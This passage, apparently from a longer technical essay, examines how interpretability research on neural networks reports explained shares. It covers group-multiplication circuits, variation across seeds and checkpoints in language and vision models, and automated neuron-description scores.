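where c⁻¹ undoes c and tr adds up the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. The total is largest when c is correct, because c⁻¹ then exactly cancels ab. On a clock the matrices are rotations, and the three steps become the clock algorithm.

Most groups have several such families of matrices, and those that cannot be split into smaller families are called irreducible representations. S₅ has six apart from a trivial one. The simplest, the sign representation, assigns +1 to a permutation made of an even number of swaps and −1 to one made of an odd number. Another, the standard representation, uses 4 × 4 matrices. A network can use one family or add up the scores from several, as an addition network does with frequencies.

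Chughtai and colleagues tested this on 56 networks, using four seeds for each combination of seven groups and two network designs. They concluded that every network used the algorithm. They also trained 50 networks on S₅ to see which representations each one learned. The sign and standard representations were the most common, and no network learned the largest one. The representations learned varied from seed to seed, which was part of their evidence against strong universality.

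The evidence was detailed for one S₅ network and much thinner for the rest. In the main network, the algorithm explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores, and removing the other 15% did not change the loss. For the 56 networks, the summary table gives only averages over four seeds, which can hide a network that fits badly. In the simpler of the two designs, S₅ networks had an average loss of about 0.00001, and keeping only the neuron activity that the algorithm uses lowered it further. In transformers trained to add on a 118-hour clock, the same test raised the average loss from about 0.0000002 to 0.255. That is more than a million times the original loss, though still far below the 4.8 or so expected from guessing. Either one poor fit among the four seeds or a moderate misfit in all of them could produce this average.

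In the simpler S₅ networks, the explanation accounted for an average of 88.9% of the variation in neuron activity, but only 12.1% corresponded to the product ρ(ab), the step that distinguishes this algorithm. The rest reflected the two inputs separately, and a different algorithm that started from the same matrices could produce that part too. Wu and colleagues later made a similar criticism, that the proposed algorithm has the neurons multiply matrices but leaves unexplained how they do so.

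To test whether size mattered, Chughtai and colleagues trained S₅ networks with 32 to 256 neurons in the hidden layer. They reported that the algorithm appeared consistently in the networks that learned to handle new inputs, but did not say how many networks failed to, so readers can't work out what share of all training runs the explanation fits.

### Permutations by elimination

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment, analysing 128 networks trained on S₅ and 100 trained on S₆, the group of 720 permutations of six objects. They concluded instead that the networks eliminate wrong answers by checking where individual objects end up, and never multiply matrices.

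For example, a neuron might check whether the combined permutation moves the fifth object to first place. If the first permutation to act moves that object to second place, it contributes −2 to the neuron's total. If the next permutation moves whatever is in second place to first place, it contributes +2, and the total is zero. The other intermediate places have their own pairs of numbers, which also cancel only when the places match. A nonzero total means that the fifth object did not end up in first place.

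A neuron of this type outputs zero whenever its total is negative, so it misses some mismatches, which other neurons with the signs reversed detect. With five objects and five places there are 25 such checks, and together they rule out all but one permutation. The set of all permutations that move a given object to a given place is one kind of *coset*, and the networks also used other kinds.

Stander and colleagues analysed only networks that had fully grokked the task, partly, they said, because such networks often contain cleaner circuits that are easier to interpret. Their result therefore applies only to the end of successful training. They list 128 and 100 runs in their appendix without saying whether they discarded any others. In the main text they describe these as the networks they trained, which suggests that they discarded none but doesn't confirm it.

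More than 99.2% of the neurons in this sample met the team's basic test for a coset pattern, most of them almost perfectly. When the researchers removed the neurons that failed the test, 126 of the 128 S₅ networks kept exactly the same accuracy, and the other two fell to 99% and 98%. Stricter thresholds also removed neurons whose pattern was merely good, which damaged some networks and not others.

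The two teams described different mechanisms. Stander and colleagues found no evidence that the networks stored or multiplied matrices, except in the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers. By their account, the other team had found such evidence because a network that counts shared cosets will produce scores that correlate with tr(ρ(ab)·ρ(c⁻¹)), even if it never computes that quantity. The earlier tests had therefore confirmed a pattern that both explanations predict.

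The coset explanation turned out to have the same weakness. Stander and colleagues had supported it with experiments that disrupted the networks in ways that should, or should not, matter if the explanation were correct. For example, reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both signs did no harm. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiments on 128 networks trained to add on a 53-hour clock. Because 53 is prime, that group has no cosets of the required kind, so the networks could not have been using the coset algorithm. The results still went in the same direction every time. Reversing one sign reduced accuracy to zero, and reversing both left it at 99.69%.

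Testing more seeds would not have exposed this problem. Stander and colleagues had 128 networks, a much larger sample than most interpretability studies, but their experiments would have given similar results for an algorithm they knew to be different. A large sample shows how often networks pass a test, but not whether the test can distinguish the right explanation from the wrong ones.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

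Wu and colleagues trained another 100 networks on S₅ and looked for an explanation that would cover both sets of observations. They noticed that the matrices in these networks shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves. For the standard representation, the set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, and each permutation of five objects rearranges them. In their explanation, a network needs at least one neuron for every ordered pair of vectors, and the neurons together give each candidate answer z the score

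−Σ bᵀρ(z)b′ · ReLU(bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′).

Here x and y are the inputs, b and b′ run over all pairs of vectors in the set, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector a must be the same in every term. If it is and no pair is missing, the score depends only on how z differs from the correct answer, so the network's confidence is the same for every input.

This explanation accounts for an earlier result that surprised Chughtai and colleagues. S₅ has two representations that use 4 × 4 matrices, and networks learned one much more often than the other. The more common one shuffles a set of five vectors, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons. The other needs a set of at least ten vectors, and therefore at least 100 of the hidden layer's 128 neurons.

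To test the explanation, the team used *compact proofs*, a method that Gross and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2024. A compact proof uses an explanation to guarantee that a network answers at least a certain share of inputs correctly. The simplest way to establish a network's accuracy is to try all 14,400 pairs of permutations, but this requires no understanding of the network. A good explanation should allow a shortcut. For these networks, the proof works in four steps:

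1. Build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly and is as close as possible to the real one.
2. Work out the margin M by which the idealized network prefers the correct answer to the best wrong one. Because the explanation makes this margin the same for all inputs, one calculation is enough.
3. For each pair of inputs x and y, calculate an upper limit L(x, y) on how far the differences between the two networks could reduce that margin.
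4. Count the pairs for which M is greater than L(x, y). The real network must answer these correctly, because its differences from the idealized one are too small to change the answer.

The guaranteed accuracy is the share of pairs that pass the last step. It cannot exceed the network's real accuracy, however bad the explanation is. A wrong explanation produces an idealized network that differs greatly from the real one, so L is large and the guaranteed accuracy falls, often to zero. The proof took an average of 0.75 seconds per network, while trying every pair took 2.20 seconds, and the proof's speed advantage grows with the size of the group.

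Wu and colleagues used a computer program to match each neuron to its vectors. Because the result depended on random choices in a clustering step, they ran the program several times for each network and kept the result with the highest guaranteed accuracy. This selection would normally inflate a score, but here every run gives a valid lower limit on accuracy, so the highest is valid too.

### One hundred networks and several explained shares

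All 100 networks had learned the task, with a mean accuracy of 100% when the team tested every pair. The explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them. The mean guarantee was 50.4%, but hardly any network had a guarantee near that figure. About half had guarantees near 100%, and most of the others had guarantees of zero.

Wu and colleagues then examined the networks with poor guarantees and found that they departed from the explanation in two ways. In some, the vector a varied between terms. These networks also had a higher loss and larger weights than the others, which suggests that training settled on a worse solution. In others, the sum lacked some pairs of vectors. The researchers suspect that these networks approximate the full sum, as a few well-chosen points can approximate the area under a curve.

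At least one of these departures occurred in 45 of the networks. Among the other 55, the mean guarantee was 91.7%. The inflation formula shows what this figure leaves out:

0.55 × 91.7% + 0.45 × m₀ = 50.4%,

where m₀ is the mean for the 45 networks with a known departure. Apart from rounding, m₀ is zero. If the team had published only the networks that fitted, it would have reported a mean guarantee 41 points too high. It avoided this by reporting both means, and its abstract gives the 45% figure.

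The 45 networks with strong guarantees must all be among the 55 that fitted the explanation, because guarantees for the networks with known departures average about zero. The other ten of the 55 showed neither departure but had guarantees below 95%, and the reported means imply that these averaged between 54% and 77%. For these ten, the explanation may be incomplete in some further way, or the proof may have given too low a guarantee.

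The 91.7% also has a weaker basis than the 50.4%. The researchers found the two departures by studying networks on which the proof had failed, then used them to decide which networks the explanation should cover. Both departures break conditions that the explanation states, so the criteria aren't arbitrary. But other failures might have led to other criteria, and the high mean for the remaining networks is partly a result of the sorting. A stronger test would be to train 100 new networks, sort them by the two criteria, and only then calculate the guarantees.

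The explained share also depended on the group. Wu and colleagues concentrated on S₅, which they described as especially convenient, partly because it has small sets of vectors for its size. In an appendix, they applied the same analysis to 100 networks on each of two other groups. On S₄, the 24 permutations of four objects, 48% of networks showed one of the departures. On A₅, the 60 permutations of five objects that consist of an even number of swaps, 78% did. The team had given the A₅ networks twice as many neurons and a weaker penalty on large weights, hoping that fewer pairs of vectors would be missing, but this made little difference. The share of networks without a known departure was 55% on S₅ and 22% on A₅.

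Even for S₅, the 100 networks represent a narrow population. They all learned from the same random 40% of the input pairs and differed only in their starting weights. Their training settings also differed from those in the two earlier studies, although Wu and colleagues noticed no important difference in the resulting networks. The 45% figure is a good estimate of how often the explanation fits networks trained this way, but it does not measure how often it would fit the earlier teams' networks.

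The most important result for judging the earlier claims is that all 100 networks matched both of the earlier descriptions. Every network had neurons that each drew on a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had reported, and that followed the coset pattern of Stander and colleagues. Wu and colleagues proved that any single input pattern with both properties must have the form that their own explanation gives it. The networks differed in how the neurons worked together, which neither earlier description specified precisely. The explained share of the same networks therefore depends on the test:

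| Test | S₅ networks that pass |
|---|---|
| Each neuron draws on one representation, as Chughtai and colleagues described | 100 of 100 |
| Neurons follow the coset pattern, as Stander and colleagues described | 100 of 100 |
| The network shows neither known departure from the explanation by Wu and colleagues | 55 of 100 |
| That explanation guarantees at least 95% accuracy | 45 of 100 |

A team that used only the first two tests could truthfully report that its description fitted every network. Readers might then conclude that researchers understood how every network computes its answers, although a stricter test supports that for about half of them. A lenient test has much the same effect as leaving out the hard cases, because it counts them as explained.

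The strictest test can also be too strict. When Wu and colleagues turned the coset explanation into a proof, it guaranteed nothing for any network, even though the coset pattern is real and explains part of what the networks do. They warn that a guarantee of zero is not strong evidence against an explanation. The third step of the proof assumes the worst about every difference between the real and idealized networks, and those differences may have a much smaller effect. Researchers also have to decide how to translate an explanation into a proof, and a poor translation can produce a weak guarantee from a good explanation. The result also depends on what they try to guarantee. When the team tried to bound the networks' loss instead of their accuracy, it got no useful result even from its own explanation.

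A high guarantee is therefore strong evidence that the explanation fits, but when the guarantee is low, someone has to examine the network to find out. The team examined the 45 networks with a known departure and found that each fails to meet at least one condition of the explanation. All 45 still solve the task perfectly, and nobody has yet fully explained how.

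## Seeds and checkpoints in language and vision models

Training a hundred copies of a large language model would cost far too much, so most claims about such models rest on a single training run. Researchers have compared runs with different seeds for smaller language models and for image models, and how much the runs agreed depended heavily on what the researchers compared.

### The models that researchers can get

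Pythia, a family of English language models with checkpoints from throughout training, is an important source of extra seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues added more in 2025, including the nine seeds that Trott analysed at each of four model sizes. The largest of these models has 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, mostly weights), which is small by today's standards.

Researchers tend to train larger models with fewer seeds. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 50 networks for each of their smaller designs but only five for each of the largest, which match GPT-2 small in size. An explanation that fitted all 50 networks could still fail on up to about 6% of networks trained the same way, at 95% confidence. For an explanation that fitted all five, that limit rises to about 45%.

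Developers also decide which networks to publish, and they have little reason to publish a run that went wrong. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained eight networks with the design of GPT-2 small, changing only the seed, and three failed to converge, which suggests how much selective publication could hide. Those three had perplexities (a measure of prediction error) of 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5, compared with 19.0 to 19.7 for the other five.

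The failed networks looked easier to interpret. Oskin scored how well a component's weights reveal which inputs drive it, and the three failed networks averaged 46.2, compared with 35.5 for the five good ones. The failed networks also had much less variety in their internal activity, which may be why they were easier to read. The network with the worst perplexity had the highest score, so a team that studied only the most readable of the eight would have studied the worst language model in the set.

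Oskin avoided this by sorting the networks by quality before calculating any readability scores, and by publishing the scores of all eight. Leaving out the failures lowers the average score from 39.5 to 35.5, so here the exclusion makes the networks look harder to interpret.

The public models are unrepresentative in other ways. Biderman and colleagues point out that most language model research examines models trained mainly on English, although papers tend to make claims about language models in general. Some methods narrow the sample further. Oskin's method assumes that the neurons in each layer take the output of that layer's attention heads as input. This isn't true of Pythia, the model family with the best supply of seeds, so Oskin excluded it and reported the exclusion.

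### Consistent timing, less consistent position

Trott studied attention heads that look back at the previous token (a word or word fragment). For a text of n tokens, the score of a head is

R = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ A(i, i − 1),

where A(i, i − 1) is the share of its attention that the head gives to token i − 1 when the network processes token i, and the sum runs from the second token to the last. A head that always looked back exactly one step would score 1.

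He calculated this score for every head in 36 Pythia networks, at 16 checkpoints each, using sentences from ten English stories. At each checkpoint he took the highest-scoring head. In all 36 networks, the highest score began to rise steeply after roughly 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. A single curve fitted to all the networks explained 95% of the variation. Larger networks started slightly earlier, rose faster and reached higher scores.

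The position of these heads varied more. In the smallest networks they formed in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed, and their position had little consistency between network sizes. Trott concluded that the timing of the heads' appearance is systematic but their position is not.

The agreement on timing is looser than it may sound. Trott's fitted curve puts the start between steps 512 and 2,000, a fourfold range. Score curves correlated at 0.99 on average for networks of the same size, but even networks of different sizes reached 0.95, partly because any two curves that start low and then climb will correlate strongly. The timing analysis follows whichever head scores highest at each checkpoint, so it would show agreement even if a different head took over halfway through training. Trott measured only where the heads attend and didn't test whether the networks use the information there.

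Trott chose these heads because they are simple and useful, and therefore likely to appear in almost any language model. He presents them as a minimum test, because findings that don't generalise here probably won't generalise anywhere. This is a legitimate reason to study an easy case, but the result from an easy case can't show how consistent other heads are.

Heads with more complicated functions may be less consistent across seeds. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) looks for heads that help a network identify the intended meaning of an ambiguous word. Its main analyses cover two Pythia networks, and an appendix repeats them for nine seeds of the smallest size at all 154 checkpoints. Biderman and colleagues, citing work by Rivière and Trott on the same ability, report that the layers containing the most important heads varied between seeds.

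Other researchers found more agreement when they compared whole networks. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps how the attention heads of a small language model respond to different kinds of token. Maps from four seeds had the same overall layout, which the researchers call "an astonishing degree of universality". The maps also differed in places, but the researchers had studied only the first seed closely and didn't know why. The shared layout is good evidence of regularity at a large scale, but weaker evidence that the details found in the first seed recur in the others.

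### Attention heads with no close match

Bali and colleagues object that earlier work often analysed single heads in isolation, "effectively cherry-picking learned modules". To avoid choosing heads by type, they included every head from 26 network designs in their comparison.

The researchers ran networks with different seeds on the same 100 prompts and recorded each head's attention pattern. For each head in one network, they found the head with the most similar pattern in the same layer of every other network. The head's stability is the average similarity of these matches, with 1 meaning that every match was identical.

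Stability averaged about 1.0 in the first layer of an eight-layer design but only about 0.70 in the fifth. The middle layers were also the least stable in the other designs, and the dip was larger in deeper networks. A score of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of the heads had a counterpart. Attention patterns contain no negative numbers, so even unrelated heads usually have some similarity, and taking the best of several candidates raises the score further.

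Choices that seem unrelated to universality also affected the result. Stability fell sharply as Bali and colleagues lengthened their prompts from 5 to 50 tokens. It rose substantially when they trained the networks with AdamW, a common optimiser that applies weight decay separately from the rest of each update. A team that tested short prompts on networks trained with AdamW would therefore find more universal heads than one that tested long prompts on networks trained without it.

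In the deeper layers, the unstable heads also influenced the network's output more than the stable heads in the same layer. Researchers who kept only heads that recur across seeds would have cleaner results but leave out some of the most influential heads.

### Equally accurate models with different circuits

Similar attention patterns don't prove that two heads do the same job, so He and colleagues compared seeds by intervening on the networks. All 30 of their recurrent networks were perfectly accurate, but some needed two units to carry the answer and others needed three or four. They ran a similar test on GPT-2 small and on five models of the same design from Stanford's Mistral project, which differ only in seed.

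Each prompt in the task named two people, and the model had to complete it with the name that appeared only once. For example, if Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands someone a drink, the answer is Mary. He and colleagues paired each prompt with another that repeated the other name, which changed the correct answer. They then replaced the outputs of a few attention heads at the last token with those heads' outputs on the other prompt. If the model switched to the other answer, those heads were enough to determine the answer.

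All six models solved at least 98.9% of the prompts. The team tested each head individually and all 10,296 pairs of heads in each model, so the circuit sizes in the table are exact except for GPT-2 small at the 95% threshold. In that case, the team tested larger sets only among the 14 most influential heads, so a set of three that includes other heads might also be enough. In the table, 8.4 means head 4 in layer 8.

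| Model | Smallest set that switches over 90% of answers | Answers switched by the best pair | Heads needed to switch over 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 46.6% | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 8.4, 10.10 | 96.3% | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 8.0, 10.7 | 90.7% | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 8.7, 10.5 | 97.5% | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 8.6, 10.0 | 90.5% | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 8.7, 9.0 | 95.6% | 2 |

At the 90% threshold, all five Mistral models need exactly two heads, and only one pair in each model reaches the threshold. At 95%, two of the five need a third head. Those two only just passed the 90% threshold, so a threshold of 91% would have separated them from the other three. Reporting the success rates of the best pairs is more informative than reporting that "all five circuits have two heads".

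OpenAI trained GPT-2 small with a different recipe from the other five models, so its differences from them can't be attributed to the seed alone. But this much-studied model is the only one of the six in which no pair of heads is close to sufficient. Generalizing from its circuit to the whole architecture would have given a wrong description of the other five.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes a mechanism by which small transformers keep track of nested brackets, using attention in layer 1. One additional seed, reported only in an appendix, reached similar accuracy on distant brackets but had the specialised attention in layer 0. The paper treats this as an open question about whether the solution is unique "rather than a failure of our discovered mechanism". That is a fair defence of the explanation for the networks it fits, but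 the extra seed is a counterexample to the claim that networks trained on this task work that way, and readers know about it only because the paper reported it.

### One image model, three seeds, three kinds of map

Seeds can also determine whether an interpretability method works. In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) tested a popular way of explaining vision transformers. These models cut an image into square patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers called a token. They usually compute their final answer from one extra token, the class token. To see where a model detects an elephant, researchers apply that final step to each patch token instead, which gives every patch an elephant score. They expect the patches that show the elephant to score highest.

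Schaffer and colleagues checked this with images in which the location of the object is known. For each image they calculated S_obj, the average score of the patches on the object, and S_bg, the average score of the background patches. They then measured

A = (number of images with S_obj > S_bg) / (number of all images).

A model counts as *aligned* if A is at least 66.7%, *inverted* if A is below 33.3%, and *unexplainable* in between. In an inverted model, the background usually gets a higher elephant score than the elephant does.

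Of 25 publicly available image classifiers, 19 were aligned, two were unexplainable and four were inverted. In the main comparison, all 26 models trained to match images with captions were inverted. Inversion was not apparent from accuracy. Two classifiers with the same design but different training procedures classified 91.2% and 92.4% of the images correctly, but A was 98.4% for the first and 6.4% for the second. Researchers who tried the method only on ordinary classifiers could easily conclude that it works on vision transformers in general.

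To isolate the effect of the seed, the team trained small models on artificial images, each showing a patterned "object" against random noise. For models that learned to match images with descriptions, they used 81 combinations of settings, with three seeds for each. The strength of the object relative to the background had the largest influence on the type of map. But in one combination, the three seeds produced one aligned, one inverted and one unexplainable model, even though models trained on the same task performed about equally well.

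That example shows that the seed alone can decide the outcome, but not how often it does. Schaffer and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with six of the 81 combinations and give no count for the rest. They report leaving out 11 of the 243 runs because those runs had not converged. Even if all 11 would have fallen into the same category, including them would change that category's share by less than five percentage points.

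The same paper also shows mathematically why better accuracy won't solve the problem. It constructs a family of weight settings for a very small transformer that differ in one number, α. Every permitted value of α gives the same, optimal answers. The maps are aligned on average when α is positive and inverted when it is −1 or lower. As α becomes very large, positive or negative, the difference between object and background disappears. Training that rewards only correct answers rewards all of these networks equally.

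A single category can include models that behave differently. A model with strong maps for half the images and inverted maps for the other half would count as unexplainable, just like a model whose maps are pure noise. In one layer of a large public classifier, the maps were inverted for images of animals and unexplainable for other images. Selecting images by subject could therefore change which of the three categories a network falls into.

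### What counts as the same circuit

How universal a circuit appears depends on what researchers accept as a match. Trott's five standards, which he calls axes of correspondence, make the options explicit:

| Axis | Two circuits correspond if they |
|---|---|
| Functional | do the same job, wherever they are in the network |
| Developmental | form after a similar amount of training |
| Positional | are in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth |
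| Relational | connect to other components in the same way |
| Configurational | occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations |

Trott's best candidate for a general mechanism is the *induction head*, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and helps predict that the token that followed it will come next again. Induction heads meet four of the five standards because they appear in models of many sizes, form at similar times, work together with previous-token heads, and tend to be at similar relative depths. But the relational match is partly true by definition, since an induction circuit must include a head that passes on information about the previous token.

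How many of the five Mistral models agree depends on the standard used. No two use the same pair of heads, but four use one head in layer 8 and one in layer 10, and all five have a pair of heads that carries the answer in more than 90% of cases. Comparing exact heads isn't informative, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, but there are good arguments for either of the other standards.

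Bali and colleagues saw a smaller effect when they relaxed their matching criterion, allowing matching heads to be in any layer rather than only the same one. Stability rose slightly, simply because each head had more candidates, and the middle layers remained the least stable.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test whether two networks use the same method without first describing what the method is. It works in four steps:

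1. Make altered copies of each network by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. The copies should still use the original's method.
2. Measure how different two networks are by checking how well a linear transformation can turn the activations of one into those of the other.
3. For each network, check whether its own altered copy is at least as close to it as the other network is.
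4. Repeat this n times and count the number of times, s, that the answer is yes.

The result, which they call congruity, is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

Each round has two comparisons, one for each network. If the networks use the same method, a network's own copy should be closer only about half the time, so s is about n and congruity is near 1. If each network's own copy is always closer, s is 2n and congruity is 0.

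Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose methods they knew. They wrote six procedures for checking whether a list contains every number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four that sort the list and two that count its entries. For each procedure they generated 100 networks, all at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between networks that used the same procedure. It averaged 0.43 between networks that used different sorting procedures, but only 0.01 between sorting networks and counting networks.

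The score can therefore reflect degrees of similarity, but someone still has to decide how much similarity is enough. Two of the 600 networks drawn at random have about a 17% chance of using the same procedure and about a 55% chance of belonging to the same broad family, sorting or counting. Both figures are correct, but a paper that reported only the second would make the networks look much more alike than one that reported only the first.

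On the name-completion task, the method gave an average congruity of 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found one mechanism in Pythia models of all sizes and another in GPT-2. But the test isn't independent of those studies, because Sun and Toneva used the circuits those studies published to decide which components they could safely alter. If a published circuit left something out, the altered copies of a model might not use the same mechanism as the original.

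### Which moment of training to study

Researchers also have to choose which training checkpoint to study. Most use the final one, but some choose a checkpoint because the mechanism is clear there, as Stander and colleagues did with networks that had fully grokked their task.

He and colleagues saw the circuit go from two heads to three and back, at the 95% threshold, in the Mistral language model with seed 21. The model's accuracy on the name task stayed between 98.5% and 99.2% over that period, and the underlying circuit changed little. At five checkpoints, the best pair of heads switched 95.8%, 93.7%, 94.4%, 94.0% and 96.3% of the answers, an average of 94.8%. A team that chose the best checkpoint would overstate the pair's average success by only 1.5 percentage points, but could report a circuit one head smaller than it would have found at three of the five checkpoints.

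The comparison also favours the final network. He and colleagues searched the earlier checkpoints only for combinations of the 14 heads that mattered most at the end of training, so they would have missed a circuit that used other heads earlier and then disappeared.

Comparing several checkpoints can also show whether different seeds lead to different results or just reach the same result at different speeds. Naomi Saphra's essay *Interpretability Creationism* describes such a case. Saphra's co-authors had trained text classifiers from different seeds and found that they fell into separate clusters, which generalised to new data in different ways. When the team examined earlier checkpoints, it found that networks near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training continued. The clusters were therefore separate outcomes rather than earlier and later stages of the same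 learning process.

In the Mistral models, the number of heads needed to reach the 95% threshold varies no more between seeds (two or three) than between checkpoints of seed 21. But the best pairs of heads in seeds 49 and 343 switched only 90.7% and 90.5% of answers, less than the best pair in seed 21 did at any of the five checkpoints. This suggests that the seeds differ, although the team followed only one model over time.

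### Leftovers from early training

Saphra argues more broadly that a finished network can contain structures it no longer needs. Like the human tailbone, they make sense only as products of an earlier stage. Other structures may be side effects that never had a function. A researcher who sees only the final network may find such a structure easy to interpret and make up a plausible story about its purpose.

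The clearest example is class-selective neurons in image classifiers, which activate mainly for one type of object. Researchers once hoped that these neurons would show how a network recognises each type. According to Biderman and colleagues, Leavitt and Morcos found in 2021 that such selectivity harmed performance, and Ranadive and colleagues showed in 2023 that the neurons were a remnant of early training. Researchers who chose these neurons because they were easy to interpret were therefore studying the wrong part of the network to explain how a well-trained one classifies images.

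Saphra's remedy is to repeat an analysis at several checkpoints and see whether the explanation still makes sense. This takes little work when the checkpoints already exist. Saphra acknowledges that observing training can't establish what causes a behaviour, which requires an experiment, and that some simple claims don't require studying training history. For example, a researcher can show that a neuron activates when a certain property is present by studying the final network alone.

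Biderman and colleagues, who include Saphra, take the argument further. They think a science of AI should explain why training produces a mechanism, and eventually predict it. One of their examples is work by Chen and colleagues on how language models acquire grammar. The models' internal representation of sentence structure appeared suddenly, shortly before their grammar improved. By changing when this representation appeared, the researchers confirmed that it led to the improvement, something no analysis of the finished model could have shown.

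Even a well-established mechanism can matter more at one stage of training than another. Induction heads form abruptly, at about the time models become better at learning from examples in their prompt. Later studies that Biderman and colleagues cite found that this ability can fade with further training, and that models rely less on induction heads for a task once they have stored that task in their weights. Researchers who study an early checkpoint could therefore overestimate how important the heads are in the finished model.

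### Mechanisms that persist

In 2024, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed several known circuits through training in Pythia models of different sizes. According to Biderman and colleagues, one of whom also worked on that study, the overall mechanisms stayed consistent while the particular neurons involved changed considerably. This is good evidence that an explanation of a final checkpoint can hold for much of training if it describes the mechanism rather than the individual components.

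However, the evidence comes from one family of models trained on the same data, and from tasks that researchers already knew how to analyse. On the name task, the mechanism that persists across Pythia differs from the one in GPT-2. Circuit size doesn't follow a simple pattern across scales either. A study by He and colleagues tested three Qwen2.5 models that recall countries' capitals almost perfectly. The smallest sets of heads that carried the answer contained three heads in the model with 0.5 billion parameters, two in the 1.5 billion model, and three in the 3 billion model.

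Biderman and colleagues conclude that researchers should describe mechanisms at whatever level stays the same across networks. They consider a claim about one numbered neuron the wrong kind of description, because a different neuron may do the same job in another run. This is sensible advice for claims about networks in general, although a team can usually find a stable level by making its description vague enough. Someone checking a single deployed model may need the details that this approach leaves out. Biderman and colleagues themselves cite studies in which networks trained for the same task developed different mechanisms and therefore behaved differently on unusual inputs.

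## Neurons and learned features: the share that can be explained

Researchers who have only one copy of a language model can still measure an explained share by counting how many of its hundreds of thousands of neurons have a good explanation. Published estimates of that share rose from about 2% in 2023 to about 90% in 2026. Models and research tools changed over those years, but so did the tests, and a much more lenient test can raise the share without any improvement in understanding.

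### How researchers score a neuron

The usual method comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Working at OpenAI, they used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024) summarise it in *Automated Interpretability*, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run the small model on 50,000 texts and keep the 20 that activate the neuron most strongly.
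2. Show these texts to GPT-4, which writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give the description to GPT-4 again, without the real activations, and have it predict how strongly the neuron will activate on each token of some test texts.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. A score of 1 means that they match perfectly, and a score of 0 means that they are unrelated.

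The correlation shows how well the description predicts the neuron, but not whether it captures what the rest of the model uses. A stricter test replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measures how much the model's output changes:

ablation score = 1 − D(predicted) / D(average).

Here D(predicted) is the average distance between the model's normal next-token probabilities and those it produces with the predicted activations. D(average) is the same distance when the neuron always outputs its average activation. This test takes a lot of compute, so the OpenAI team mostly used the correlation, which it considered a reasonable substitute. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* later examined the descriptions in which GPT-4 had been most confident. Even these had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model handled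 the concepts described.

The choice of test texts also affects the score. Most neurons activate rarely, so a random sample of texts contains few activations to predict. The OpenAI team therefore also reported scores on a mixture of random texts and the texts that activate the neuron most. These scores were higher, but the mixture mainly tests whether a description distinguishes very strong activations from none. It contains few of the weak and moderate activations, where a neuron is more likely to respond to something the description doesn't cover.

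A description can also score well even if it is too broad. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that activates on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Given the description "the word stop", the simulator would predict activation on every "stop", but its predictions could correlate highly with the real activations.

A high automated score doesn't establish that a neuron responds to only one kind of text. *DUNE* (2026) shows three neurons from a small Gemma model with scores of 0.64, 0.79 and 0.93, and the one that scored 0.93 responded to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. *DUNE* uses these neurons as illustrations, so they don't show how common such cases are. *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that requiring a single description for each neuron encourages vague generalisations.

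The score also depends on how hard researchers search for a description. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) had a language model write several descriptions of each neuron and kept the one that scored best. Five descriptions of one neuron scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. According to the best one, the neuron responds to word fragments such as "ab" and "stab". Keeping the top scorer is legitimate because the aim is to find the best available description, but the final score should come from texts that were not used to choose it.

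Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce chose the best of 25 descriptions for each of the 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For a subset of neurons that people had also described, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the human ones 0.55. Both figures come from tests on strongly activating texts mixed with random ones. The researchers note that some behaviours depend on weaker activations, which their descriptions may not cover.

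### Chosen examples and whole populations

OpenAI published a description and a score for every one of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons. It reported that more than 1,000 descriptions, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, while the vast majority scored poorly. If OpenAI had published only the high-scoring descriptions, readers would not have known how poorly most of the other 306,000 scored.

Selecting neurons by explanation score would also have excluded many of those researchers most wanted to explain. OpenAI found most of the well-explained neurons uninteresting, and found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 could not explain well.

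In the same project, the team also searched one layer for directions in activation space that are easy to explain. Each direction combines many neurons, and the team adjusted the directions until a description predicted them well. These directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's individual neurons. The layer therefore contains some directions that are easy to describe, but because the team chose them for their scores, the result doesn't show how much of the layer's activity they account for.

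In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 paper on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues first examined a few chosen features closely, including ones for DNA sequences and Hebrew text, and then used a broader sample to assess interpretability "outside of those cherry-picked features". They divided each neuron's or feature's range of activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled texts from all of them. One of the researchers rated the results without knowing which came from neurons and which from features.

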